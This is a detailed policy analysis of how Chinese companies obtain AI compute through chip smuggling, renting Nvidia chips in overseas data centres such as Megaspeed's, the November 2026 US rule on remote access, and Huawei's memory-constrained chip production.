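Smuggling would explain why the gap runs in this direction. A smuggler has good reason to hide a shipment to China from the Malaysian authorities, but less reason to hide it from Chinese customs, since the chips can be sold legally once they arrive. The gap could also have an innocent explanation, because countries usually record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are believed to be going. China could therefore record a server assembled in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong as an import from Malaysia, even though Malaysia never recorded it as an export to China.

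If the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of smuggled AI servers at the Super Micro price, about $17,700 per H100e, it would represent

$3.2 billion ÷ $17,700 ≈ 180,000 H100e

If the importers declared black-market prices instead, the same gap would be only 90,000 to 120,000 H100e. Either way, the gap is consistent with a total in the hundreds of thousands, because Malaysia is only one possible route. But it can't show whether the total is closer to 300,000 or 1 million.

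### What the buyer pays

Epoch AI puts black-market prices at roughly 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges. The few deals with known figures mostly fit that range. One dealer reportedly sold servers with 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 per chip, when Nvidia's average price for that generation was about $25,000. Another charged $103 million for about 2,000 chips that would have cost around $50 million from the manufacturer. A third charged only about 1.3 times the original price for 4,800 chips, so large orders may get a discount.

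At $50,000 each, $1 billion buys 20,000 H100s, while an American company could get up to 40,000 for the same money. By the autumn of 2026, the asking price in mainland China was $111,000 per H200, nearly four times the typical $30,000 for a chip of that generation. At that price, $1 billion would have bought about 9,000.

The buyer also gets less for the money. Nvidia doesn't service large clusters of smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk says it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them. In a cluster of tens of thousands of chips, some part fails almost every day, so a company without spare parts or the manufacturer's help would lose computing time or have to buy extra chips as replacements.

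Most lots of smuggled chips are small. One seller told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. A company that wanted 50,000 would have to combine many such purchases, probably of different chip models, or set up its own supply line abroad.

The legal risk falls mostly on the people who get the chips out of other countries. In the Super Micro case, the main export charge carries up to 20 years in prison. Singapore has arrested three people over servers worth $390 million. A buyer in China is unlikely to be prosecuted at home, but officials elsewhere can seize its shipments, and the US government can put it on the Entity List. Being listed is a more serious threat to a company like ByteDance, which does business worldwide, than to a small data centre operator that already has no hope of a licence.

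### Whether smuggling could supply a frontier cluster

The known quantities are large enough to train strong models. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, so the 2,400 chips in the $120 million order could have trained it in about seven weeks. The whole Super Micro order, if it had all gone to one cluster, could have trained something much larger. Grok 4, one of the biggest training runs of 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 30% of the chips' peak speed, that is

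5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (141,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.3) ≈ 12 million seconds ≈ 138 days

However, prosecutors describe several brokers and customers, and nobody has publicly shown that so many of the servers ended up in one place. The largest American sites have also grown since. A company that had obtained every chip Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought into China through 2025 would have about 60% of the compute that Colossus 2 had in June 2026. At the 2025 rate, all the smugglers together would need more than two years to supply a site of that size.

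Smuggling could in principle grow to match. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled between 2024 and 2025, and enforcement is limited. CNAS calculated that three reported smuggling cases probably yielded $140 million in profit, more than twice what BIS spends each year enforcing export controls. A large Chinese data centre full of smuggled chips would be visible in satellite images, but its owner would have little reason to hide it from the Chinese authorities.

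The difficulty is getting so many chips out of the legal supply chain. A buyer abroad has to explain why it needs them, and larger orders draw more questions. The order for 2,400 H100s was big enough that Nvidia carried out an on-site inspection. The two largest known schemes involved companies that could pass as operators of big data centres, and both schemes are now under investigation or in court. There may be equally large schemes that nobody has found, which is why the upper end of Epoch AI's range is so high.

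Prices suggest that smugglers can't easily increase supply. A dealer who bought an H200 at the usual price in late 2026 and sold it in China for the asking price would make about $80,000 before expenses, or $640,000 on a server of eight. If dealers could easily bring in more, competition should have reduced that margin, but prices tripled in a year. Some of the increase may come from the worldwide chip shortage, and buyers don't always pay the asking price, but a margin that large is hard to explain unless dealers are struggling to get enough chips.

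Demand for smuggled chips also depends on what companies can buy legally. Smuggling seems to have surged when Washington stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, and black-market buyers became less eager when Washington allowed sales again. Nvidia is no longer shipping licensed H200s and Beijing is holding back those already in Hong Kong, so Chinese companies have more reason to pay black-market prices than they did when Epoch AI made its estimate.

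## Megaspeed and the 2026 rule on renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia's best chips in another country instead of smuggling them. The chips stayed in a data centre in Malaysia or Indonesia, for example, and engineers in China ran programs on them over the internet. Until November 2026 this was generally legal, even for chips that were illegal to ship to China.

Renting could also cost less than buying on the black market. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, reports that Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. That is $80,000 per chip. Ten months later, sellers in mainland China were asking $111,000 for an H200, which has about 40% of the B200's rated speed. An H200 buyer keeps the chip, but also has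 to pay for electricity and a building to house it.

### Why renting did not count as exporting

US export rules apply when someone ships a chip to another country or hands it to a new user there. In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing capacity over a network is not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. Exporting advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore or Indonesia also required no licence. A Singaporean company could therefore buy Nvidia's best chips, install them in Malaysia and rent them to ByteDance without needing US permission.

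Chinese companies could also rent chips inside the United States. Tan thinks they mostly preferred other countries because the US government has more power to gather intelligence at home.

The House of Representatives tried twice to end the practice. A Remote Access Security Act it passed in 2024 stalled in the Senate. The House passed a new version on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill had not become law when BIS issued its own rule in November.

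### Who rented, and how much

Chinese developers moved more of their training abroad after Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025. TechSpot, a technology news site, quotes a data centre executive in Singapore who called renting "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted the latest hardware and had to comply with the export rules.

Both small and large companies rented chips abroad. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia to train AI for finance and science. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. According to Tan, at least eleven organisations with links to the Chinese state have sought restricted American technology through foreign cloud services.

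The largest known arrangement is between ByteDance and Oracle. According to SemiAnalysis, ByteDance is Oracle's biggest customer, and their largest joint cluster, in Southeast Asia, could reach the equivalent of about 250,000 B300s. That would be 625,000 H100e, more than half the compute Colossus 2 had in June 2026.

Nobody publishes a total, so King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound, 670,000 H100e, comes from deals that journalists and companies have reported. For the upper bound, King started with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and took away what Chinese companies could not be renting:

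1. Leaving out sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves about 16 million.
2. Leaving out the compute that American AI laboratories use leaves about 11 million.
3. Sorting through the smaller owners brings the figure down to about 9 million.

The upper bound covers everything anyone could rent, and other customers must be using most of it. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower bound if the reports are accurate. ChinaTalk's median is higher, at about 1 million. Both estimates depend on press reports about the same few large projects, so they only weakly confirm each other.

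It is also unclear how much the rented chips add to China's own. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* uses King's lower bound of 670,000 H100e and estimates an increase of about 60%, which implies that China has around 1.1 million H100e of its own. That is close to Epoch AI's count, which excludes smuggled chips. If smuggled chips are included, as in ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million, the increase is 37%.

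Chinese developers who train models on rented chips abroad shouldn't be held back much by the short delay on the line to China, because the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the data centre. Distance would matter if a developer tried to join chips in several countries into a single cluster. ChinaTalk doubted that rented chips could be used for large training runs because of the delay, but a reader commenting on the article explained why it shouldn't matter much and suggested that restrictions on sending Chinese user data abroad were a bigger obstacle. The reports about Alibaba and ByteDance support the reader.

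### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect that it also diverted chips to China.

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer. It took its present name in March 2023, when all its shares went to a British Virgin Islands company whose name matched the Chinese name of Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman. By November, a Singaporean businessman's company held the shares. Megaspeed's assets then grew about 90-fold in a year, to almost $3 billion at the end of 2024, according to ABC News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026), an Associated Press story that draws on Singapore's corporate records.

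Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia reportedly catalogued about 86,000. The other 50,000 are listed as missing in Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling cases. They may have been smuggled, but they could also have been in storage, on their way to a data centre or at a site that nobody inspected.

The reported value of Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia is high for these chip counts. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports that Alice Huang helped to arrange $12 billion in deals between the two companies. For 136,000 chips, that is $88,000 each, about twice the price of a Blackwell chip. The deals may have included other equipment, or chips that never arrived, or Megaspeed may have imported more than 136,000 chips.

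Even without smuggling any chips, Megaspeed could have supplied Chinese companies with a large amount of compute, because renting chips to them did not require a licence at the time. If its 86,000 catalogued chips are a similar mix of models to the missing ones, they come to about 190,000 H100e, more than twice the compute of Huawei's Horinger campus.

### Investigations and the Entity List

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. This account comes from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments, reported in ABC News' *Trump administration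 moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The statement refers only to criminal conduct "that may have occurred".

Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia. The authorities questioned Alice Huang and withheld her passport. They suspected she had given inaccurate information to play down her role in the company, but concluded they didn't have enough evidence of a crime.

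According to *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as questions swirl about Megaspeed* (2026), the Financial Times reported that a network of companies linked to Alice Huang helped smuggle chips through Southeast Asia and sell them on China's black market. American prosecutors alleged in December that some of the servers in the Super Micro case were for Megaspeed. Megaspeed says that it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. It has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation.

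On 23 November 2026 BIS announced it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say any had occurred. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

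Sellers now need a licence to supply the seven companies with anything that US export rules cover, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. Megaspeed can keep the chips it has, but many replacement parts and software updates will also need a licence, so its data centres may become harder to maintain.

The government acted 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, criticised the Commerce Department for the delay, and Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after admitting to an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. BIS issued its rule on renting chips abroad four days later. It announced the Megaspeed listing hours after Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November,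 according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content, since Wiley's lawyers describe it as long-awaited.

### Who needs a licence now

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It places the licence requirement on whoever supplies the chips to a data centre and leaves the 2009 opinion on cloud services partly in place.

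Suppose a Malaysian company orders Nvidia chips and plans to rent them to a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance. Whether the supplier needs a licence for this use depends on three tests, which Morrison Foerster sets out:

1. **Knowledge.** The supplier must know, at the time of the sale, that the data centre will serve such a customer. US export rules count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a supplier can't protect itself by declining to ask.
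2. **Headquarters.** The customer or its ultimate parent must have its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. ByteDance's subsidiary meets this test because its parent is in China.
3. **Amount.** The data centre must provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of compute to such companies.

The licence requirement also covers a change of use, so an operator can't avoid the rule by buying chips for one customer and later renting them to another. The rule also counts "linked data centres" together, meaning sites that share resources, balance their workloads and replicate data as one system. An operator therefore can't avoid it by dividing a large Chinese customer's work between connected buildings.

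Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". This could be a strong threat to a company that plans to buy more American chips, but not to one content with those it has. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule contains contestable claims about whether some earlier rental arrangements were legal, so operators may also have to worry about past business.

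According to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), the rule exempts compute for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. The exemption matters a great deal to ByteDance and Alibaba, whose main products depend on such systems. It also creates a problem for inspectors, because the same chips can be used to recommend videos one day and train a language model the next.

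The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customers are. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. American companies are exempt from this requirement if they file monthly reports. Oracle can therefore send chips to its own data centres in Malaysia without this licence, but its supplier still needs a licence if it knows the chips will serve ByteDance above the threshold.

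In the same rule, BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had stopped enforcing 18 months earlier. The repeal removed the controls on the weights of certain AI models. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so it can still regulate those made in Taiwan.

### The threshold in chips

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. Nvidia's B300 can do about 13,500 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 54,000. The threshold is therefore

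12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 54,000 ≈ 220 B300s

The B300 counts as 3.4 H100s here, rather than the 2.5 in Epoch AI's conversion, because BIS uses the number format that gives the highest result. A customer who trains with 8-bit numbers therefore gets less compute under the threshold from B300s than from H100s.

This is a small amount of compute. The 760 H100s would fit in 95 servers and draw just under a megawatt before cooling. The known rentals are far above the threshold:

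| | H100e | Compared with 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3's training cluster | 2,048 | 2.7 times |
| INF Tech's rented chips in Indonesia | About 5,800 | 8 times |
| Tencent's deal in Japan | About 37,500 | 49 times |
| ByteDance and Oracle's largest cluster, at full size | About 625,000 | 820 times |
| Colossus 2 in June 2026 | 1,112,000 | 1,460 times |

At the speed DeepSeek reported, 760 H100s would need about five months to repeat V3's training run. They would need about 70 years for a run the size of Grok 4's, assuming 30% of peak speed. Without a licence, a Chinese company can therefore still rent enough compute abroad to adapt existing models or train a modest one, but not enough to train a model that competes with the best.

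The threshold is also stricter than the one in the Diffusion Rule, which the new rule replaces. The Diffusion Rule would have let a single recipient import up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, under a small-order exemption, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. The new limit applies to everything a data centre provides to the companies concerned, regardless of when it bought the chips.

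A company could try to stay under the limit by renting a little compute at each of many unconnected sites, but it would need more than 130 sites to get 100,000 H100e. It could use separate sites to answer users' questions, but it couldn't easily train one large model across them, because the connections needed for training would make them "linked" data centres under the rule.

### What Chinese developers stand to lose

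The 90 days had not run out by early December 2026, so most of the evidence about the rule's effects is predictions. If Chinese companies lost everything they rent abroad, ChinaTalk's estimate of their total compute would fall by more than a third. The actual loss should be smaller, since BIS can grant licences, recommendation systems are exempt and some rentals will stay below the threshold. But the rented chips are mostly newer than those in China, so losing them would matter more than the fall in total compute suggests.

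The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign data centres. The frontier advances 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so an extra six months between releases could leave Moonshot up to seven points further behind just before each new model. The prediction is plausible because Moonshot was already short of compute, though the sources may have had reasons to exaggerate.

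Companies that rent chips to Chinese customers could also lose a lot. Tan reports that these customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity under contracts of five to seven years. The owners may have borrowed against those contracts, and they now need either a licence or new customers.

### Lost sales and Chinese alternatives

Critics say controls on cloud computing hurt American companies' business, because data centres that lose Chinese customers will buy fewer American chips and checking every customer's ownership costs money. But while chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell them to other buyers. The loss falls more heavily on the owners of data-centre buildings in Malaysia or Indonesia, because American developers may not want to put their most valuable models there.

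Tan also warns that foreign data centres could turn to Chinese chips to avoid the paperwork, and that their countries might then adopt Chinese technical standards. This is a reasonable long-term worry, but Chinese suppliers have few chips to export. By ChinaTalk's estimate, Chinese companies rent roughly 1 million H100e. Replacing that would take about 1.35 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, well above the highest estimate of its output in 2025.

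Supporters of the controls dispute that renting keeps Chinese developers loyal to American technology. They argue that it helps those developers build models that compete with American ones, perhaps at a lower price. Both effects can be real, because a developer that trains on Nvidia's chips in Malaysia keeps writing software for them, but its finished model takes customers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

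### Sovereignty and retaliation

Under the rule, the US government can decide whom a data centre in Malaysia may serve, even if its owner, staff and customer are all outside the United States. Southeast Asian governments have reason to object, since they lose revenue and some control over business in their own countries. BIS has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. According to Stan, the possible penalties include import restrictions and further licence requirements.

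Countries have few alternatives to Nvidia for now, which weakens the usual argument that a seller may set conditions on what it sells and buyers who dislike them can go elsewhere. Singapore has still cooperated. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he did not want companies to use and abuse the country to get around US controls, but that Singapore could not investigate everything that happened to chips after they left.

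China can retaliate more forcefully. When the United States extended its controls to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies in 2025, Beijing restricted exports of rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which American weapons makers need. Both governments backed down in a one-year truce. Tan says Washington can use restrictions on cloud access as leverage only once, and might want to save them for a more dangerous moment. Supporters say the restrictions give Washington bargaining power, because threatening to refuse a chip sale means little if the buyer can rent a better chip in a nearby country. Trump's remark about avoiding a "blow up" suggests that fear of retaliation had already delayed action against Megaspeed.

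American law lets the government collect information from US cloud companies about their foreign customers, which may reveal what Chinese developers who rent from those companies are working on. The law gives Washington much less insight into the customers of a Singaporean company like Megaspeed, so the US also loses intelligence when Chinese developers rent there instead.

### Whether BIS can enforce the rule

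A Chinese company can hide behind a shell company, disguise its location or spread its work over several providers. Megaspeed shows how hard ownership can be to establish. Public records have listed a Singaporean owner since 2023, but Culper Research quoted an employee who said Alice Huang was "actually still our boss". Culper is a short seller, so it profits if the share prices of companies it criticises fall. BIS has few people to check such things, and Tan notes that congressional auditors found it already struggling to enforce the controls on hardware.

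Supporters answer that the companies that sell and rent out the chips can do most of the checking. The rule requires them to investigate who owns and controls their customers. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* argues for a legal duty on cloud providers to verify their customers and report them to the government, an idea that both the Biden and Trump administrations have put forward. Tan suggests concentrating on customers who rent large amounts of compute and on those with links to listed companies. This would make the work manageable, since far fewer customers rent 10,000 chips than ten. But the rule's threshold of 220 B300s is low enough to include many ordinary business customers, and BIS might catch more serious violations if it examined only the largest clusters closely.

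Even with more staff, BIS would lack authority over some rentals. The rule covers exports and transfers within foreign countries, and BIS says it is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the controls. When Nvidia sells chips to an American company for use in Texas, it exports nothing, so a Chinese company can apparently still rent them there. If the rule makes renting in Malaysia difficult, some customers may move to American data centres and accept the risk of surveillance.

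The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap by letting BIS regulate remote access itself, but the House and Senate texts differ on which services they cover. The Senate version covers only renting basic computing infrastructure. IAPS objects that a company could train the same model on a managed service, in which the cloud provider runs the machines and supplies the training software. The House version is broad enough to include finished software that customers use online, so it could give BIS power over who may use American AI models.

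## Huawei and the cost of making chips at home

China could avoid both American export controls and black-market prices by making enough good AI chips itself. The Chinese state and Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, are paying for a whole supply chain, from the machines that print circuits to the factories that make memory.

### What China spends

The Chinese government named hardware as a weak point in its 2017 national AI plan (Blablová and Rahman, 2025, *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*). It has since supported chipmakers with investment funds and subsidies, including a significant amount for SMIC, China's leading contract manufacturer. In May 2024, the industry's main state fund, often called the Big Fund, registered 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) of capital for its third round.

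Private money has followed. In 2026 investors valued CXMT, China's largest memory maker, at about 500 billion yuan on its first day of trading. ByteDance has signed a $7 billion supply agreement with CXMT, according to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026).

But foreign competitors spend more. The three companies that make Nvidia's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will put hundreds of billions of dollars into new factories by 2030, according to Epoch AI. In late 2025 American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as Chinese ones, and McGuire cites a Goldman Sachs projection of nine times by 2027. McGuire thinks the gap exists mainly because Chinese companies can't get enough chips to fill more data centres. If so, more money wouldn't quickly end the shortage.

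### Printing processors with older machines

The United States and its allies restrict sales of advanced lithography machines to China, so SMIC can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet models at any price. It relies on older machines that use deep ultraviolet light, which has a longer wavelength. SMIC exposes the same layer several times with different patterns to print finer features than this light would normally allow. Every extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of error, so the factory makes fewer chips at a higher cost.

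Epoch AI thinks China's own advanced chipmaking machines probably won't be ready until after 2030. In the speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025), one of Huawei's leaders, repeated an earlier warning that mainland China would trail in manufacturing technology "for a relatively long time".

The older machines limit how many transistors fit on a chip. SMIC's best process in mass production packs about 113 million into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips packs about 224 million. Both manufacturers plan denser processes, and Epoch AI expects TSMC's advantage to stay at roughly two to one through 2030.

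A designer can make up for low density with a larger die (the piece of silicon that holds the circuits), but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. The share of dies that work is called the yield. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone processor with a yield of 70%. If defects are equally common everywhere, a die of area *A* has a yield of

0.7^(*A* ÷ 137)

which is 35% at 400 mm², 18% at 665 mm² and 12% at 800 mm². These are illustrations, not measurements, but Blablová and Rahman reported in 2025 that SMIC's yields on this class of process were below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC.

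Huawei has responded by making its dies smaller. The Ascend 910C, its main AI chip in 2025, has two dies of about 665 mm² each, and TSMC reportedly made many of them. McGuire says that TSMC illicitly produced nearly 3 million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. The newer Ascend 950 depends much more on SMIC and has two dies of about 400 mm² each. In the example above, that change would double the yield. The smaller dies also have less area for computation, so the 950 is rated at 0.51 H100e, compared with 0.76 for the 910C.

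### The shortage of memory

In 2026 HBM limited Huawei's output more than processors did. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before US controls on it took effect, but Epoch AI expects them to use it up this year. CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, are only starting to replace it. No Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026).

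Huawei therefore sells the Ascend 950 in two versions. The 950PR has slower memory that probably isn't true HBM. It is meant for processing a user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation but relatively little memory traffic. The 950DT has two and a half times the memory bandwidth and is meant for training and generating answers.

Prices show how scarce HBM has become. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a broker in Shenzhen who said that a unit of HBM3E, a recent type, cost several hundred dollars a year ago and now costs about $4,000. A 950DT has four memory stacks, which would cost $16,000 at that price, not far below the roughly $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for the whole chip. Huawei has reportedly asked some customers to find their own memory. It has also raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia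 AI chip reign*.

*Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Huawei plans to present its own HBM design in February 2027, with twice as many data connections as the current standard. A good design would help with speed, but Huawei's more urgent problem is how many stacks its suppliers can make.

### More silicon and bigger systems

Huawei has promised to double the speed of its chips with each generation, which would make the Ascend 970 of 2028 four times as fast as the 950. SMIC's next process should increase transistor density by only about 20%. Most of the remaining speedup, a factor of about 3.3 (4 ÷ 1.2), would have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package.

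Packages with more parts fail more often. If each part attaches correctly 98% of the time, a package with 10 parts works 82% of the time, and one with 20 parts works 67% of the time. Each failure can waste good dies and scarce memory.

Huawei also links more chips together. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 systems based on the 910C by September 2026, according to 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026). If each system had 384 chips, they would hold at least 384,000 in total, or about 290,000 H100e. The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, joins up to 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets. Its rated compute is about 4,100 H100e, which Nvidia can match with 23 racks of B300s.

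In Nvidia's rack, every chip can send data to any other at full speed. Huawei can't offer this across thousands of chips, so distant chips share connections that may become congested, and programmers have to assign tasks that exchange a lot of data to nearby chips. Huawei says its network lets a cluster of 100,000 chips use 35% of its rated speed, up from 20%, which would mean the same chips do 1.75 times as much work (李, 2026, *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场*). But according to Epoch AI, Huawei hasn't published the network measurements needed to judge its largest systems.

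Huawei's chips are also harder to program. CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software, is more than a decade younger, and developers complain of crashes and poor documentation. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips.

More chips also need more power. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 16,000 Ascends in CloudMatrix systems draw about 23 megawatts. If they are 910Cs, they provide about 530 H100e per megawatt, a little more than Huawei's Horinger campus and less than half as much as Colossus 2. China can supply the extra power more easily than most countries, since McGuire rates its electricity generation as at least equal to America's. At 1.44 kilowatts per chip and an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year's electricity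 costs about $1,000 per chip. That is a small sum next to the chip's price, so cheap power makes Huawei's approach affordable but saves only a small part of the total cost.

### Less than 4% of Nvidia's output

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 chip production by calculating how many chips each source of memory can support. The last two columns follow from the chips' rated speeds.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
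|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 0.76 | 327,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | | 867,000 |

The total is close to Epoch AI's own median of 880,000 H100e. For Nvidia, Epoch AI expects 5.9 million chips, mostly Blackwell Ultra and Rubin, with a combined 23 million H100e:

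880,000 ÷ 23 million ≈ 3.8%

Nvidia makes almost four times as many chips as Huawei, and each is rated about 6.6 times as fast. Huawei's share could be as high as 6% within Epoch AI's ranges.

The 950DT figures look optimistic. Volume supply will start only at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍* (2026), a report on the Chinese investment site 中财网. Without any 950DTs, Huawei's total would be about 706,000 H100e, or 3% of Nvidia's.

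McGuire reached a similar result in December 2025 from different production figures. Even if Huawei made 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, its compute would equal 4% of Nvidia's in the first year and 2% in the second. The percentage falls because Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025 and should be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027.

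### Ten times the memory in 2028

To see what holds Huawei back, Epoch AI also compared Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM. The gap is Nvidia's advantage in usable memory multiplied by its advantage in compute per gigabyte:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Chinese memory makers would quickly narrow the part of the gap due to memory, but Nvidia's chips would improve so much that the total gap only halves. Huawei would make just under 1 million H100e in 2028, and Nvidia nearly 100 million.

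If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers provided that year, it would have 11 times the memory and could make about 11 million H100e, still only 11% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI considers this much smuggling implausible, because the memory would cost over $40 billion even at a low price of $15 per gigabyte. At $4,000 for a stack of 24 to 36 gigabytes, it would cost $300 to $440 billion. The calculation also assumes that SMIC could make 11 times as many processors.

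The estimate for 2028 depends on several assumptions that could be wrong:

- **Chinese memory.** Epoch AI assumes that CXMT will devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025, and that Huawei will get 65% of the output. If Huawei got three times as much memory as this implies, it would still produce only about 3% as much compute as Nvidia.
- **Nvidia's memory.** Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes for each Rubin Ultra, the chip it expects to dominate Nvidia's production in 2028. Nvidia originally planned about 1 terabyte. With that much, the same supply of HBM would be enough for only a quarter as many chips, and the gap could shrink to about 25-fold.
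- **Manufacturing.** SMIC might get better lithography machines early, through a change in the controls or a Chinese breakthrough. That would help with density and yield, but new machines take time to install and tune.
- **Real performance.** Rated speed may be the wrong measure. By memory bandwidth, which matters more for many kinds of inference, Huawei's 2028 output would be 3.2% of Nvidia's instead of 1%.

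None of these alone would bring Huawei close to Nvidia. Epoch AI finds a gap of more than 20-fold even at the extremes of its ranges, though those ranges can't account for events like a sudden end to export controls.

Huawei's latest news doesn't change the outlook much. In September it moved the launch of the Ascend 960DT to early 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. The 960DT is twice as fast as the 950DT but has 288 gigabytes of memory, three times as much as the version of the 950DT in Epoch AI's model. As long as memory is the limit, each gigabyte would support about a third less compute than it does in that version.

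The comparison also leaves out other companies on both sides. Cambricon, Huawei's strongest Chinese competitor, shipped an estimated 142,000 AI chips in 2025, but Google and Amazon have their own chips, and their output is much larger.

### Models trained on Chinese chips

A country can be far behind in total compute and still have enough for a few large models. In 2026 the delivery company Meituan said that it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham checked whether this was possible. The model uses about 48 billion parameters per token and learned from 35 trillion tokens:

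6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meituan said that its chips had less memory than an H800, which suggests they were Huawei's older 910B or something similar. At 30% of their rated speed, 50,000 of those chips would take about three weeks to train LongCat without interruption, or 33 days with the analysts' allowance for failures and restarts. Meituan's claim is therefore believable, although it hasn't published how long training took or how often the chips failed. LongCat used three times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 but a fiftieth of Grok 4's estimated total, and it scores well below the best models.

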